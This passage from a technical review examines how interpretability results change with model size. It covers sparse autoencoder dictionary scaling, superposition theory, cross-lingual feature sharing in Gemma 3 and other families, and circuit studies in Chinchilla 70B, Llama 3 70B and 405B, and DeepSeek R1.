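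Larger dictionaries split some features but keep others. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in a dictionary had a match in every larger one, and common features were more likely to persist. Researchers comparing models of different sizes could start with features that persist across dictionary sizes, since these are less likely to be products of the method.

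*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs that learn how long each feature tends to stay active as a model reads. Across seven Pythia models from 160M to 12B parameters, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features, the typical duration generally rose with model size (rank correlation 0.89). The paper suggests that larger models may keep track of more long-range information. Another possible explanation is that a dictionary too small for the larger models keeps broad features, such as the topic of a text, and drops brief, specific ones. Repeating the measurement with several dictionary sizes would help to separate the two explanations.

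*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counted features that respond to only one token. They made up 0.47% of the dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B, which fits the idea that larger models use more abstract features. But SAEs from a different suite found almost none in Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size to Gemma 2 9B, so much of a difference like this may come from the SAEs rather than model size.

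*SAIF* (2025), a study of features for following instructions, suggests that a small dictionary can work better on a larger model. In Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 features yielded almost nothing interpretable, while one of about 65,000 worked well. In Gemma 2 9B, even the smallest dictionary was enough. This is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, who measured how well an SAE reconstructs everything in the activations. A larger model might represent instructions more prominently and still have many more features overall.

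### Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

Training SAEs for a whole model family is expensive, so most researchers rely on published ones. Two suites now each apply one method to several sizes of a recent family. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al., 2025) covers Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B parameters. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* is the main comparison across sizes with Gemma Scope 2 so far. It studies how feature overlap depends on script, language and meaning. It used dictionaries of 16,384 features for the 1B, 12B and 27B models, so it probably describes the 27B model most coarsely. To check whether this affected the result, the study varied the dictionary size and the number of active features for the 27B model, and the same factors still mattered. The pattern also appeared in Llama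 3.1 8B with SAEs from another suite, which makes it one of the better-tested stable results.

Qwen-Scope instead increases the size of the dictionary with the width of the residual stream.

| Model | Version | Stream width | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Base | 2,048 | 32K |
| Qwen3 8B | Base | 4,096 | 64K |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (MoE) | Base | 2,048 | 32K and 128K |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Base | 2,048 | 32K |
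| Qwen3.5 9B | Base | 4,096 | 64K |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Post-trained | 5,120 | 80K |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (MoE) | Base | 2,048 | 32K and 128K |

All the dense models have 16 dictionary features per dimension of the residual stream, with either 50 or 100 active at a time. But the suite contains only one dense scaling series. Qwen3 has two dense sizes, too few for a trend, and Qwen3.5 has three, but only the largest, 27B, is post-trained. A feature that first appears at 27B could therefore be due to post-training rather than size.

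Keeping the ratio of dictionary size to model width constant also doesn't ensure that a dictionary is the right size. Qwen3.5 27B has 13.5 times as many parameters as the 2B model but a dictionary only 2.5 times as large. The 35B-A3B model has the same width as the 2B, so the rule would give them dictionaries of the same size. Qwen added a dictionary four times as large for each MoE model to capture finer features. The number of active features stays at 50 or 100 for every dense model, although a larger model may use more features at once. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead increased the number of active features with width in models from 0.5B to 8B.

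The demonstrations in *Qwen-Scope* are meant to help people develop models, not compare model sizes. In one, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers found a strongly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model went back to English. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour in that model. To learn how the feature changes with model size, researchers would have to find its counterpart in other models and suppress it there too.

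### Superposition and width

Superposition, the overlap of feature directions, lets researchers make a prediction about model size without having to find particular features. Gurnee and colleagues found an example of superposition in Pythia 1B. Three neurons in an early layer all responded to "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

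Suppose that a model represents *ν* features as vectors of length 1 in a stream of width *m*, with *ν* larger than *m*. Their average squared overlap is then at least

(*ν* − *m*) / (*m*(*ν* − 1)),

which is close to 1/*m* when there are many more features than dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this result to explain why wider models make better predictions. In a small artificial network that had to store many features, the most common features came close to this minimum overlap, and the network's error fell in proportion to 1/*m*. When the width doubles, the squared overlap halves, almost regardless of how many features there are. A probe for one feature should then pick up less interference from the others, which would help to explain why probes often work better on larger models.

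Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100M to 70B parameters. They treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlap between the vectors that the output layer uses to score tokens. The squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*, and the part of the models' loss that depends on size fell as *m*<sup>−0.91</sup>, close to the predicted exponent of −1.

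This evidence comes from language models, but it covers only their last step. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that the measurements don't identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Tokens are also unusually simple features. The result doesn't show how much directions for truth or geography overlap in the middle layers.

The theory is hard to extrapolate to frontier models because their width may not grow steadily with parameter count. From the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues estimated that the number of parameters grows with the width *m* as *m*<sup>2.52</sup>, so doubling the width takes almost six times as many parameters. If that continued from 70B to one trillion parameters, the squared overlap would fall to about a third. But they note that models above 70B have grown mainly by adding layers. Qwen3.5 397B-A17B is narrower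 than the dense 27B model, so the theory predicts 25% more overlap in the larger model. Extrapolations of overlap should therefore use width rather than parameter count.

The theory also suggests that dictionaries may need to grow faster than model width. In a model of width *m*, the number of vectors that can have close to the minimum overlap is about *m*<sup>2</sup>/2, which quadruples when the width doubles. This number grows about sixfold between Qwen3.5 2B and 27B, while Qwen-Scope's dictionary grows 2.5-fold. If larger models use the added capacity to represent more features, even Qwen-Scope describes the 27B model more coarsely than the 2B.

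Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied when new features appear. They found that a narrow network can ignore some features completely, even when all of them are equally common. As the network gets wider it represents more of them, until it has room for all at a critical width of about

*m*\* ∼ *E* log(*n*/*E*),

up to a constant factor, where *n* is the total number of features and *E* the average number active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, the formula gives about 265. When some features are more common than others, the network represents the common ones first.

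This matches Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that models add rarer features as they grow. It also implies that a small model is least informative about rare features, since it would leave them out. However, Guo and colleagues tested the idea only in an artificial network without transformer layers, where features occur independently. In text, many features occur together, and a model may need extra layers as well as extra width to compute a new one.

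### Are larger models easier to interpret?

Less overlap could make individual units easier to understand, and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with people. For each of about 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine image-recognition networks, participants saw images that activate the unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

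People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to interpret, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret than those in GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and differed in architecture, so they weren't a scaling series. The result is still evidence against the idea that making a network larger reliably makes its single units clearer.

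Studies of language models from the same year found some improvements with size, but they measured different things. Gurnee and colleagues searched for the neuron that best matched a feature they had already chosen, and larger models have many more neurons to choose from. Zimmermann and colleagues drew their units at random, so their result better describes a typical unit. The Llama 2 probes show that a linear method can extract more from a larger model, but most of that model's neurons could still be as confusing as those in a smaller one.

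*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to the vision test. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and each explanation was scored on how well it predicted where the feature is active. For Gemma 2 9B, SAE features from a dictionary of 131,000 had a median score of 0.76 on one test. Neurons from the same model scored about 0.6, and features from an untrained SAE scored 0.55. Among the Gemma SAEs, the one with the largest dictionary scored best.

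This shows that a better tool makes a given model more interpretable, but not that a larger model is easier to interpret. The scores also depend on the judge, because larger language models gave the same explanations higher scores. A fair test across sizes would need one judge, randomly chosen features and dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. Based on Gao and colleagues' results, such dictionaries would have to grow with the model, so there would be more features to explain even if each were as clear as before.

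## Language-independent concepts and model size

A multilingual model could represent the meaning of English "small", French "petit" and Chinese "小" with three separate features, or with one feature that responds to all three words. Several studies report that larger models share more of their features between languages. If size has this effect, a frontier model should share even more than the largest open models do, and researchers should be able to learn something about how it handles Chinese from a feature they find in English text.

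### Two ways to measure sharing

The simpler method compares the features active on a sentence with those active on its translation, usually by their Jaccard overlap. Any two sentences share some active features, such as those for the end of a sentence, so researchers also measure the overlap between unrelated sentences as a baseline.

Overlap doesn't show whether the model uses the common features in the same way in both languages. Swapping a concept from one language into another tests this more directly. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with Llama 2 7B and prompts that ask for the translation of a single word:

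1. They ran the model on several prompts that translate "book" between different pairs of languages.
2. At the last token of the word for "book", they recorded the residual stream from a chosen layer upwards, and averaged it over the prompts.
3. They inserted this average at the same place in a prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon".

When the swap began in the first half of the layers, the model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "book". The swap changed the concept but not the output language, so the model can handle the two separately. Using the averaged concept also produced better translations than an ordinary prompt did. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging them would probably have made the translations worse.

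In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) caution against overinterpreting such improvements. They checked translations by hand and found that some of the gains came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, or translating a word it would otherwise have copied. Neither change requires a better representation of the concept.

### Shared concepts in small and large open models

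Early work with open models found concepts shared across languages at every model size, but didn't measure whether sharing increases with size. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied all three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream of an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

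When the model translated French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens showed no sensible word in the first half of the layers. In later layers, the English word "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 70B model, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese in the last ten layers. The 7B and 13B models showed the same sequence.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, rather than translating everything into English first, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. Most of the residual stream in those layers points in directions that the logit lens can't decode, so it could hold plenty of information other than English words.

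Dumas and colleagues got similar results from concept swaps in six other models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B. Earlier, *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022) found the same pattern of similarity across layers at every model size in the XLM-R and XGLM families. All of this is evidence that the mechanism is stable across model sizes rather than sharper in larger models.

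In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect grammatical properties, such as plural number or past tense, in 23 languages. They then found the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe. Two languages shared up to half of these features for the same property. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

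Ablating the features that mattered in at least two languages reduced the probes' performance to 61% on average in Llama 3 8B. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of them reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. The overlap was about as high in Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, as in Aya 23 8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. But both models have 8 billion parameters, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of size.

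### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

Only the developer of a closed model can run these experiments on it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, completes "the opposite of small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites become active. These features activate a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. Interventions supported this account, since features taken from an English prompt could also change the answer in French and Chinese.

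Anthropic also compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared "more than twice the proportion of its features" between languages compared with a smaller model. The difference was most noticeable between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from a commercial model, but it is hard to use for a projection. Anthropic doesn't name the smaller model or give the size of either one, so the ratio can't be turned into a rate of growth. Two models are also too few to show whether a trend is levelling off.

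### Serbian in two scripts

Converting Serbian text between alphabets holds meaning constant better than translation does, because a translation rarely means exactly the same thing as the original. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. The two versions share no tokens, so any feature that responds to both must respond to something other than spelling.

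Karne (2026, *One Language, Two Scripts*) used this to study five Gemma 3 models with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. The test set has 30 triplets, each with a sentence, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne recorded which features were active at each sentence's last token, measured how much these features overlapped between sentences, and averaged the overlaps over three or four layers per model. The table combines Karne's figures for the two scripts. The third row is the first minus the second.

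| Average overlap of active features | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.571 | 0.624 | 0.649 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.417 | 0.321 | 0.246 | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| Gap | 0.084 | 0.216 | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.438 |
| Paraphrases, different scripts | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.459 | 0.478 | 0.469 |
| Paraphrases, same script | 0.614 | 0.546 | 0.523 | 0.521 | 0.503 |

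Suppose every sentence activates 100 features. In the 270M model, about 67 of them would also be active on the same sentence in the other script, but 59 would be active even on an unrelated sentence. In the 27B model, the numbers would be 79 and 35. The small model has many features that respond to both scripts, but few of them depend much on what the sentence means.

The gap grows by 0.354 from the smallest model to the largest. Of this, 0.206 (58%) comes from the falling baseline, as larger models share less between sentences with different meanings. The other 42% comes from the rising overlap between identical sentences, so it would be misleading to describe the result simply as larger models sharing more. From 4B to 27B, however, the rising overlap accounts for 69% of the growth.

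Karne's English results suggest why the baseline falls. In the 270M model, unrelated sentences overlapped by 0.48 in Serbian (within the same script) and by 0.35 in English. In the 27B model, the figures were 0.21 and 0.19. The small model seems to have distinguished Serbian sentences poorly, perhaps because many of its active features indicated little more than that the text was Serbian.

The difference between paraphrases and unrelated sentences supports the same conclusion. In English it was 0.28 at both 270M and 27B, a hundredfold increase in model size. In Serbian it rose from 0.13 to 0.29 and was already close to the English figure by 12B. Much of the apparent trend towards abstraction could therefore come from larger models learning Serbian better.

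### Why the overlap between paraphrases stays flat

When Karne changed both the script and the wording, the overlap stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 at every model size. The overlap should have risen with size if larger models represented meaning in a purely abstract form. Karne suggests that larger models get better at recognising the same content in another script but also become more sensitive to exact wording, and that these two effects cancel out.

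The last two rows of the table support this. When two sentences are paraphrases in the same script, so that only the wording differs, their overlap falls from 0.61 in the 270M model to 0.50 in the 27B model. Changing the script as well lowers the overlap by another 0.12 in the 270M model but only 0.03 in the 27B model. This smaller drop is probably the clearest evidence of script-independence in the data, since it doesn't depend on the baseline of unrelated sentences.

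It also means that a conclusion drawn from the smallest model would have been wrong for the largest. On average across the models, Karne found that changing the script alters the active features less than paraphrasing does. In the 270M model, changing the script alters them more, with an overlap of 0.50 compared with 0.61 for paraphrasing. The two overlaps are about equal at 1B, and Karne's conclusion holds from 4B upwards.

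The importance of wording is less certain. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* found that wording made little difference in the same model family. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Karne looked only at the last token. A sentence ends in the same word in either script, but its paraphrase may end in a different word, which would exaggerate the effect of wording.

### What a fixed dictionary contributes

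Karne used dictionaries of 65,536 features for every model. In the 270M model, a dictionary of that size might split one feature into a Latin and a Cyrillic version, which would lower the overlap between scripts. In the 27B model, it might merge separate features, which would raise the overlap. Some of the increase from 0.50 to 0.65 could come from these effects.

But merging features should also raise the overlap between unrelated sentences, which instead fell by half, so the dictionary alone doesn't easily explain both changes. Chance doesn't explain the baseline overlap of 0.42 either. Two random sets of features would overlap that much only if each contained about 59% of the dictionary, and an SAE activates a tiny fraction of its features at once.

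*Qwen-Scope*, whose dictionaries grow with the width of the model, compared the features most associated with toxic text in different languages. These features overlapped somewhat more, and more consistently, in Qwen3 8B than in Qwen3 1.7B. So the trend can appear even when the larger model has the larger dictionary, though this comparison covers only two models and one kind of content.

The results may also depend on the threshold above which Karne counted a feature as active, which was the same for every model although typical activations may differ between models. Sharing also varies with depth, so an average over three or four layers depends on which layers are chosen. Running the same sentences through several dictionary sizes for each model, at more layers, would settle most of these doubts. Karne also notes that the study measures overlap without intervening on the features, so it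 doesn't establish that the model uses them to understand both scripts.

### Capacity, exposure or ability

A common explanation for why models share representations across languages is limited capacity. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) argues that a model with few parameters has to use them efficiently, so it represents only once what languages have in common. A model with more parameters than it needs can represent each language separately. This explains why models share at all, but it predicts that sharing decreases with size, the opposite of what Karne and Anthropic found.

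*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) identified the neurons that represent grammatical properties in three older models, covering 43 languages. It found that the neurons for different languages overlapped less in the larger version of XLM-R than in the smaller one. But the overlap also grew with the amount of training text in a language, which suggests exposure as a second explanation for differences in overlap.

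There is good evidence that exposure to a language matters. Körner and colleagues swapped concepts at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a far smaller model than Llama 2 70B. A shared concept space appeared early in training, but how well a language aligned with it depended on that language's share of the training text. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), models trained separately on one language each represented translated sentences more similarly as their training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Each model had to represent only one language, so a shortage of capacity for multiple languages can't explain the growing similarity.

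Google also trained the larger Gemma 3 models in Karne's series on more text. If Serbian made up the same share of each dataset, the 27B model saw seven times as much of it as the 1B model. Comparing these models therefore can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of more Serbian.

The third explanation, general ability, has some support from comparisons of models of the same size. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for neurons that matter in all six languages they studied and neurons that matter in only one. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose with each generation from Qwen1.5 7B to Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B. Across groups of similar-sized models like this one, the ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with multilingual test scores. Newer generations usually also have more training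 data, so this doesn't separate ability from exposure, but it does show that sharing can increase without an increase in size.

Size may still help. *ATLAS* (2025), which measured how training on one language affects another, found that larger models gain modestly more from languages that help each other and lose much less from languages that interfere. A larger model may have room for both precise shared concepts and the particulars of each language, while a small one may share crude features because it has no more precise ones. That would fit both the high baseline in Gemma 3 270M and the flat result in English. On current evidence, though, exposure and ability explain more of the trend than size does.

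### Series where sharing stalls or reverses

The trend is much less clear outside Gemma and Claude. *Sharing Matters* (2024) compared four BLOOMZ models from 0.56B to 7.1B parameters on a reasoning task and found no clear relationship between size and how languages share neurons, though it notes that this range of sizes may be too small. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) followed three sizes of the related BLOOM models through training. The overlap between languages tended to rise but sometimes dropped sharply, especially in the smaller models. If a small model's final checkpoint fell during one of these drops, a researcher without the earlier checkpoints could mistake the drop for an effect of size.

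Attention heads don't show a uniform trend with model size either. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) located the heads that make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages and five model families. The models used similar heads for languages that change the verb's ending. English does so only in the third person singular, and its heads were most similar to those of the other languages in those cases. But the similarity between languages rose with model size in some families and levelled off in others.

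*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) compared five models while they solved the same mathematics problems in six languages. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had 128 active features at a time. The table shows the share of these features that two languages had in common, over the layers studied.

| Model | Problems used | Share of active features in common |
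|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 151 and 202 | from 11–15% up to 50–62% with depth |
| Gemma 3 4B | 137 | 87–96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 63 | 1–17% |

The two Qwen3 models had nearly the same results, although one has more than twice as many parameters, but models of about 4B parameters differed greatly from each other. Bogdanov and Huang used only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, which removes some of the difference in ability between the Qwen3 models. That may be why size made so little difference, which would fit the idea that ability drives the trend.

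They also tested whether shared features are interchangeable by replacing their values in one language with those from another and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. Overlap was a poor guide to this. When they trained a second set of SAEs to represent a problem similarly in every language, the similarity increased at nearly every layer of every model. The swaps became less disruptive per shared feature in both Qwen3 models, but more disruptive in Gemma at all 16 layers tested. Rising overlap across a series of models therefore isn't enough to tell whether the larger model has features that do the same job in both languages.

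### How an added language shifts a concept

A concept that several languages share in a model may differ from the one the model would have learned from only one of those languages. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, all with the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Some were trained on English alone and the others on English and one of eight other languages.

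To compare two models, they rotated one model's activations to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts lay along 50 contrasts. "Wedding dress", for instance, might lie closer to "red" or to "white". As a control, they compared English-only models that differed only in their random seed.

In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models placed English concepts differently from the English-only models, by more than the random seed could explain. The difference remained when both models were trained on the same amount of English, and when they were trained on different English documents. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the added language. On average, the shift was largest in the middle layers, where Anthropic and *Qwen-Scope* found the most sharing across languages.

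This is consistent with the finding that languages share features. If English and Chinese use one representation of "wedding dress", training text in either language can change it, so some shift is to be expected. A frontier model may well have a single concept of a wedding dress for all its languages, but its exact place among other concepts will be hard for outsiders to predict, because it depends on the mix of training languages, which they don't know.

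The shifts may be smaller in practice. These models were small and were trained on at most about 100 million tokens, with only one training run for each added language. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the relations they measured among concepts were nearly identical in three much larger models, which three companies had trained on different data. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only one model size, so it is unknown whether the effect of an added language grows or shrinks with size.

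### What to expect from larger models

In Karne's series, the overlap between identical sentences in two scripts rose by about 0.022 each time the number of parameters doubled. If that rate held beyond 27B, a model a hundred times as large would have an overlap of about 0.80. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on five models from one family, and there are reasons to expect the curve to flatten.

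An overlap can't exceed 1, and the practical ceiling must be lower because a model needs some features that distinguish scripts to continue a Cyrillic text in Cyrillic. The baseline has even less room to change. At 27B, it is already within 0.02 of the overlap between unrelated English sentences, and it can't fall below zero. The gap between the overlap and the baseline grows by 0.07 per doubling of model size between the two smallest models, but by only 0.04 between the two largest.

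If greater size mainly helps models catch up in languages they know poorly, the trend should end at a different size for each language. English hardly improved between 270M and 27B, and Serbian had almost caught up with it by 12B. A frontier model would then differ most from Gemma 3 27B in languages with much less training text than Serbian, and hardly at all in French or German. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on the Gemma models in rarer languages. The amount of overlap found in Gemma shouldn't be applied to other families, because Gemma and Llama differ so much at the same size.

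More sharing also wouldn't make a model equally good in every language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested, even small ones, matched the names of people and places across languages, often for more than 95% of facts. But their answers to the same factual question in different languages were much less consistent, scoring 0.35 for Gemma 1B and 0.64 for Gemma 12B. Models rarely answered consistently without matching the names, so matching seems necessary, but models also have to retrieve the fact. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found that a fivefold increase in size made answers more accurate but not more consistent. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models were better at using knowledge from one language in another, but the gains shrank as the models grew.

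For agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the gap between languages can even widen as models grow. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested four Qwen3.5 models in English and ten other languages. The larger models did better in the other languages too, but improved more in English. English led the average of the other languages by 8.1 percentage points for the 35B-A3B model and 12.7 points for the 397B-A17B model.

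## Direct studies of open models with 70 billion parameters or more

Most scaling series end well below the size of a frontier model. Researchers can test a series' predictions at larger sizes by directly studying one much larger model. These studies are expensive, so researchers have usually had to choose between examining a small part of the model closely and examining more of it coarsely.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

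An early test of circuit methods at this size used a closed model, Google DeepMind's 70B Chinchilla, which is about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at the company studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions. Working out that the second option is right takes knowledge, but turning this into the answer "B" is a simple operation that might have a traceable circuit.

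Lieberum and colleagues first calculated how much each component's output directly raises the score of the correct letter. Because layers only add to the residual stream, one run of the model is enough to estimate this for all 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

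The attention patterns then suggested how the last part of the circuit works. Some heads, called content gatherers, move information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the label of that option, and copy the letter to the output. The attention patterns ruled out another mechanism that Lieberum and colleagues had thought possible, in which the model attaches each letter to the text of its option and reads the letter from there, much as induction heads do. A guess based on this mechanism from small models would therefore have been wrong.

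The methods for finding components therefore worked at 70B, but it was harder to establish what information the heads use. The queries and keys of the correct letter heads could be reduced to three dimensions without loss of performance, and in the head that contributed most, the keys for A, B, C and D lay at the corners of a tetrahedron. This suggested that the heads pick out "the Nth item in a list", whatever its label. But that is only part of the explanation. When random letters replaced A to D, the three dimensions accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, and with the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly and these heads didn't seem to contribute at all.

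Lieberum and colleagues couldn't study how the circuit changes with size, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the multiple-choice task. The 1B and 7B models chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing, while the 70B model did so 68% of the time. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the small models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard. Li and Subramani's later work supports this, since they were able to study a multiple-choice task in models with only 2B to 4B parameters. The size at which a circuit appears in one model family can therefore be a poor guide to the size at which it appears in newer families.

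### How Llama 3 70B keeps track of beliefs

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a mechanism in a very large open model. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters act without seeing each other. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes each container holds, the model should answer "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup.

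According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in five steps:

1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. These marks are called ordering IDs. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first".
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle, next to the beer's own. The copies work like an address.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their ordering IDs to the last token of the prompt. These copies work like a pointer.
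4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the ordering ID stored there, "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. "First drink" then serves as a new pointer. Attention matches it to the word "beer" and retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

The procedure is well suited to tasks where the question comes after the story, because the model can store addresses as it processes the story and then look up only what the question requires.

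The main evidence comes from copying activations from one story into another. Suppose the first story is the one above, but the question is about Carla and her cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the second story, Carla's action comes first and her drink is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of the second story into the first. If the copied residual stream already contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

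Each prediction held over a different range of layers. When the swap took place between layers 34 and 52 of 80, the model consistently answered "beer". When it took place after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. Prakash and colleagues got the same results when they swapped only a small set of directions instead of the whole residual stream.

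If the story also says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses a third lookback, between layers 24 and 31, to add her actions to what Bob believes. This lookback probably retrieves the ordering ID of the character Bob observes.

The steps seem to carry over to other kinds of stories better than the directions do. In BigToM, a set of more varied stories, the pointer for the answer was in nearly the same layers (33 to 51), but very different directions encoded it. This is another reason to expect the steps, rather than the directions, to carry over to a frontier model.

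### The same tests at 405B

Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 405B, again with 80 pairs of stories per experiment, and concluded that it uses the same mechanism. They also found the mechanism in Qwen2.5 14B. For both models, they swapped only whole residual streams, because they lacked the computing power to search for the relevant directions. The test that produces "beer" is still informative, since copying an answer from either story couldn't produce that word. But the 405B results don't show whether the ordering IDs occupy only a few directions, as they do in the 70B model.

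Prakash and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 405B with Llama 3 70B, which is from an earlier release. One advantage of this choice is that the two models are more independent of each other than the 405B and 70B models of Llama 3.1, because the 405B model helped to post-train Llama 3.1 70B but not Llama 3 70B.

They tested smaller Llama models only on their answers. The table gives the share of stories that some of the instruction-tuned models answered correctly.

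| Model | Characters can't see each other | Story says who sees whom | Internals studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9% | 8.5% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 31.0% | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.2% | 92.3% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.3% | 97.0% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8% | 71.9% | No |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.2% | 91.2% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.7% | 38.8% | No |

Prakash and colleagues studied only models that scored above 80% in both conditions. This is reasonable for explaining how a model succeeds, but it leaves open how the mechanism develops. Llama 3.1 8B might use lookbacks unreliably, or it might use a different method that sometimes works. Qwen2.5 7B would be a good model to study next, because it correctly answers almost all questions about the simpler stories.

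Qwen2.5 7B did much better than Gemma 3 27B, so size alone doesn't determine which models can do the task. Some parts of the lookback mechanism may also exist in models much smaller than 14B, since *Mixing Mechanisms* found related ones in models as small as 2B.

### Sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2

The lookback study began with a hypothesis about one task. SAEs allow a broader search, and Goodfire has trained them on several very large open models, starting with Llama 3.3 70B. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work on the largest models.

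In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), Goodfire described two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Goodfire trained one SAE on R1's activations from general reasoning problems and the other on those from mathematics. The SAEs contained features for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another.

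Goodfire published both SAEs. Since few researchers can run R1 themselves, it also published examples of the text that activates each feature most, so others can check what a feature responds to. These features alone don't explain how R1 backtracks. Researchers would still have to find out what inside the model activates the backtracking feature and how later layers use it, as Prakash and colleagues did for ordering IDs.

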